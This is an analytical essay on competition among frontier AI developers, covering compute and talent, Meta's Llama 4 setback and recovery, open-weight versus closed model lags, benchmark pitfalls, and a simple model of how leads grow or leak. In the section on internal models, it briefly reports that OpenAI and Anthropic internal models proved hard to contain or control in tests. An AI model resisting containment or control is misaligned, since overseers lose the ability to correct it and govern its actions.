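The inputs also depend on each other, so copying all of them is harder than one would expect from the ranking. Better engineering makes each chip more useful, and engineers have more chances to learn when they have more chips.

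### Is money or skill the real barrier?

Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that having more money helps a company stay ahead. It guesses that training on a leader's answers narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times, but doesn't close it. Leaders can also copy their followers' methods by reading their papers. Companies with more money can hire better researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI has similarly told investors that its computing power gives it an edge over Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026).

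Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly, according to a chart from R&D World. A competitor with the same methods and a hundredth of the budget could build a respectable model, but it could not test as many ideas or serve as many people.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, argues that a frontier model requires data, talent and computing power. Meta is the best test of whether a company can do without one of them. It had plenty of money and chips, and its Llama 3 models were among the best open-weight models of 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed almost everyone when it came out in April 2025. Understanding AI reports that a special version had ranked near the top of a leaderboard based on users' votes, but Meta released different versions to the public.

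Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Training its 288 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Meta also reported a respectable training speed on 32,000 chips, so it was keeping them busy. SemiAnalysis blamed poor technical choices and coordination, including an attention design that handled long texts badly, a change partway through training in how tokens were assigned to experts, and a switch to web data that Meta had not cleaned well enough. Good experiments should have caught some of these problems before the full training run.

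Meta responded by buying talent. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Pay packages in its recruiting drive reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Fortune, 2026). Meta released no new language model for a year after Llama 4.

The rebuilt team's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* reported that the company's new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta chose the comparison, and Maverick was a weak baseline. Still, spending on chips is unlikely to explain a gain of that size within one company, because the comparison already accounts for compute. Meta admitted that Muse Spark still lagged in coding and long tasks.

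By October Meta was competitive again. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reported that it trained Muse Wonder at a gigawatt-scale data centre. In Meta's own tests, the model matched or beat the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on many tasks. Outside evaluators were also impressed. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one of them, Vals, ranked it first on cybersecurity.

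Meta's failure and recovery show that capital isn't enough without know-how, but that a company with enough capital can buy the know-how in about 16 months. The Scale AI deal cost about a tenth of the $145 billion that Meta plans to invest in 2026, mostly in computing power, so the know-how probably cost less than the computing power. Very few companies could afford both. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, left OpenAI with a lot of know-how and little money, and used what they knew to attract the investors and customers who now pay for its chips.

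## How long do technical leads last, and could they start to grow?

The best closed models are usually four to eight months ahead of the best open-weight ones. Rivals catch up with each model fairly quickly, and the leaders stay ahead by releasing better ones. Public tests show little sign that the gap is growing fast, but they don't cover models that laboratories use only internally. If those models speed up research enough, being ahead could start to help a laboratory get further ahead.

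### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its newer findings on particular skills. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

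| Comparison | Period or model | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American, general ability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
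| Chinese and American, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, spring 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It re-estimates all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the other model in at least 5% of these re-estimates.

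This test is generous to open models because scores that differ slightly can count as equal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but both scores are uncertain by several points, so they could count as a match. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

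A month's lead also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a four-month lead today is about as large a gap as a lead of nearly eight months was before then.

When comparing Chinese and American models, Epoch AI counted two models as equal if they were within one point of each other. The Chinese lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are largely the same.

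The American leaders are much closer to each other. The two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 was well within the margin of error and amounted to less than two months of progress.

### Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Ergo was the first product of a model "production line" Amazon had started building about 11 months earlier. Like Meta's recovery, this suggests that a company with enough money can become competitive in about a year. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with the leading Chinese open-weight model and one of the best closed models.

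| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public, science) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |

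On Amazon's private tasks, Opus 5.5 was 20 points ahead of Ergo on ordinary software work and 40 points ahead on long tasks, although the first two rows alone would suggest that open models had caught up. Amazon drew these tasks from its own businesses, which may have helped Ergo beat Kimi. Opus's lead over Ergo is more convincing than Ergo's lead over Kimi, because Amazon published the results in an announcement meant to promote Ergo.

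Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro looked closer to the frontier at its launch on 23 October. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) called it a historic release. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the same index. New American models explain at most part of this change, because Kimi's own score had dropped to 46 or 47. Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests, so the October and December gaps aren't comparable.

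EconoTimes also reports that on a different measure, the Progress Index, Kimi took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American closed model, and Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5.

Many customers don't need the best model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs regard this as a security risk. American companies that share the concern can now choose open-weight models from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and several start-ups, though Fried notes that these are less capable than frontier models.

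### Why test scores can mislead

Benchmarks understate a lead when developers tune their models for public tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that were not public. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%.

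Scores on the science test are also close to the maximum, which makes the difference look smaller. CAISI therefore estimated a single ability score for each model from all the tasks, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

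Rankings can make a follower look better still. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building user interfaces on Arena, an evaluation site. Yet on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

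A week after K3's launch, government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, K3 gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20.

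Tests can also overstate a lead. AISI did not optimise its setup for each open-weight model, so it probably underestimated what these models could do. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28, so a user could run DeepSeek more than 40 times for the same money. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Repeated attempts help only when the user can easily tell which one worked, and a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time.

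### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

Public comparisons measure a follower's lag from the date the leader releases a model, which may be long after the leader began using it. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model internally for five months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release and releases its own model immediately. The measured lag is four months, but the follower is nine months behind.

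Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap because companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The difference may now be large. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

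Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily increase a laboratory's advantage. If the laboratory has to lock the model down because it can't control it, the model may not do much useful research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

### Does a lead pay?

The price of using a model with a given level of capability falls very quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard exam cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. A company that stopped improving its models would soon have to sell access to them for a tiny fraction of the original price.

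A better model can still be worth a much higher price. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per attempt. Opus 5.5 cost about ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If F is what a failed attempt costs the customer, the average total costs are

Ergo: $1.41 + 0.346 × F

Opus 5.5: $14.10 + 0.147 × F

The two are equal when F is about $64, which is 38 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour. A customer who loses more than that from each failure should pay for Opus, while one who can discard failures at little cost should use Ergo. The same technical lead can therefore be valuable in one market and worthless in another.

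Most customers seem to stay with closed models even when cheaper alternatives are available. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in 2025 that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at about six times the average price of open ones. On those figures, closed models took about 96% of the revenue. Some users stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They may have distrusted the benchmarks or not wanted to retest what they had built.

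Switching costs protect a company only for a while, because customers can start new projects with a different supplier even if they never move their old ones. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year. But it also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%.

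Some companies can also make money without the best model. Fried points out that Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it, which a company that sells only models can't do. Amazon also sells access to Claude, so it profits whichever model its cloud customers choose.

Being at the frontier brings in a lot of money. Anthropic took in more revenue in the second quarter of 2026 than it spent on research and development in the entire first half of the year. But it has to keep spending heavily to stay at the frontier, unlike a patent holder, who can collect royalties without doing more research.

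### "We have no moat"

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published a Google researcher's leaked memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is something that keeps competitors away. The researcher argued that volunteers working with Meta's leaked LLaMA model were improving faster than Google, because new methods let them adapt a model for about $100. The researcher predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were of similar quality.

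The memo's point about secrecy has held up well. The memo noted that Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, so Google could assume those companies knew whatever it knew. Open-weight models have also stayed within months of the frontier since the memo.

But customers did pay, because the free models were usually not quite as good. Part of the memo's evidence came from small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, and these models turned out to have copied mostly its style. The author also thought that small models, improved quickly, would beat large ones in the long run. Instead, the best open-weight models became enormous. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that many volunteers used. Well-funded companies now build the leading open models, so the lack of a moat around the methods has helped other rich companies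 more than hobbyists.

### A simple model of leads and leaks

A small mathematical model can show why a laboratory that keeps making discoveries may still not pull further ahead. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Let x be the leader's private efficiency lead on a logarithmic scale, so that x = 1 means a tenfold lead and x = 2 a hundredfold one. Then

change in x per year = s − d × x

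If each year new secrets add s to a laboratory's lead and a fraction d of the lead leaks to rivals, the lead x stops growing when the two amounts are equal, at x = s/d.

Suppose new secrets would triple the lead each year if nothing leaked, so s = log₁₀ 3 = 0.48. If half the lead leaks every six months, d is 0.693/0.5 = 1.39, and x settles at 0.34, a 2.2-fold lead. If half takes two years to leak, d is 0.35 and the lead settles at 24-fold. If better methods and data make the field ten times more efficient each year, these leads equal about four months and 17 months of progress. The four-month figure matches Epoch's estimate only by coincidence, since the real gap also reflects differences in compute.

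Now suppose that a better private model speeds up the leader's research in proportion to its lead, at a rate r:

change in x per year = s + r × x − d × x

The lead then settles at s/(d − r), but only if r is smaller than d. The table uses the six-month half-life.

| r | Extra private progress from a tenfold lead | Where the leader's advantage ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 2.2-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold a year | 5-fold |
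| 1.2 | 16-fold a year | About 360-fold |
| 1.39 | 24-fold a year | Triples every year without limit |
| 1.6 | 40-fold a year | Grows faster and faster without limit |

A modest increase in r has little effect when r is well below the threshold but a large effect near it. With the two-year half-life, the threshold is much lower, and a tenfold lead would need to add only about 2.2-fold a year for the advantage to grow without limit. Better secrecy therefore both raises the level at which an ordinary lead settles and makes a runaway lead easier to start.

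No real lead grows forever. Discoveries get harder to find, and a large lead gives rivals more reason to recruit or steal, so r would probably fall and d might rise.

### The case for convergence

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models built on a limited budget will eventually approach the performance of the best ones. Each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before, while better hardware and shared methods keep helping everyone. So even a company that increases its compute exponentially faster than the rest would end up with little advantage.

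The table illustrates the argument with invented growth rates. Each year, hardware and shared methods make both developers' compute four times as effective, and the leader also triples its spending. Avoidable error is the part of the loss that a perfect model would not have, and it starts at 1 for both developers. It is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues derive this figure from DeepMind's Chinchilla results.

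| Years | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference | Follower's error divided by leader's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.013 | 29 |

The difference grows for about three and a half years and then shrinks towards zero, but the ratio keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a maximum is meek. Under mild conditions, a measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow-growing function of the compute C.

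The ratio of error rates matters for work that takes many steps. If a model makes an error on a fraction ε of its steps and any error ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. With a 1% error rate, that is 69 steps, and with 0.1% it is 690. A leader with a tenth of the error rate can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This may be part of why Ergo matched Opus 5.5 on one public coding test but fell far behind on Amazon's longest tasks.

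Customers will care about different measures. A cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so hardly anyone would pay for a stronger program to beat human players. But if contracts go to whichever model is best, the leader can win every one with a tiny advantage.

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could slow the followers a lot. Their result holds only in the long run, and only if shared progress doesn't stop completely. A gap that takes ten years to halve does little to help a company that has to raise money this year.

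### The case for divergence

A laboratory's best model could help it build the next one before rivals have anything similar. Until recently, companies released their best models fairly soon, so rivals could use them for research and train their own models on the answers. If companies kept their best models internal, rivals would lose both benefits, along with the hints that a launch provides. Such a hint helped DeepSeek narrow its search after OpenAI announced o1.

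Keeping a model internal would therefore both raise r and lower d, but the laboratory would give up the revenue that pays for its chips. It could lose less revenue by selling a weaker model and using the stronger one for research, though rivals might then win its customers with a better model than the one it sells. Keeping the stronger model internal also wouldn't stop employees from changing jobs.

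The value of r depends on how much more the private model helps than the models rivals can buy. If public models double every lab's research speed and the private model makes the leader's research 2.2 times as fast, the leader is only 10% faster than its rivals. Automation could therefore speed up the whole field greatly without changing the gap much.

The time experiments take also limits how much models can speed up research. Suppose 60% of a project's time goes to coding and analysis, and the rest to waiting for training runs. If a model does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.06)). Even if coding and analysis were instant, it would go only 2.5 times as fast. Good models might get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

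### What evidence bears on r and d?

The best evidence on d comes from cases where a rival had to rediscover a method. The 130 days between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the outline of a successful method spreads within months once its owner has announced it. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly the details of data and infrastructure spread, or discoveries that nobody outside knows to look for. We can't determine d from the overall lag between models either, because a follower with little compute would lag even if it knew everything the leader knew.

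In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest improvements in hacking that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that open-weight models might not match these gains on the usual schedule. In July, Kimi K3 completed the institute's simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven, UK AISI and CAISI reported. By October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking. Followers were closing in on the April models at roughly the usual speed, although the leaders had improved further by then.

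There is much less evidence on r. Economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI laboratories in 2025 to estimate whether research labour can replace compute for experiments. In one version of their analysis it could, which would allow automation to speed up research a great deal. In another, which accounted for how large frontier experiments had become, labour and compute had to grow together. The data cover too few laboratories to establish which version is right.

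Researchers' own impressions are an unreliable guide to r. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help. A laboratory could measure r more directly by giving some teams its internal model and others the best public one, then comparing how much compute their discoveries save.

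So far, the public gaps are easier to explain if r is smaller than d. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag rose only slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025. But if r has already passed d, the lead would grow first among internal models, which these comparisons leave out. Outsiders could check this if laboratories let evaluators test those models and record when each one first reached a given level, even if it was never sold.
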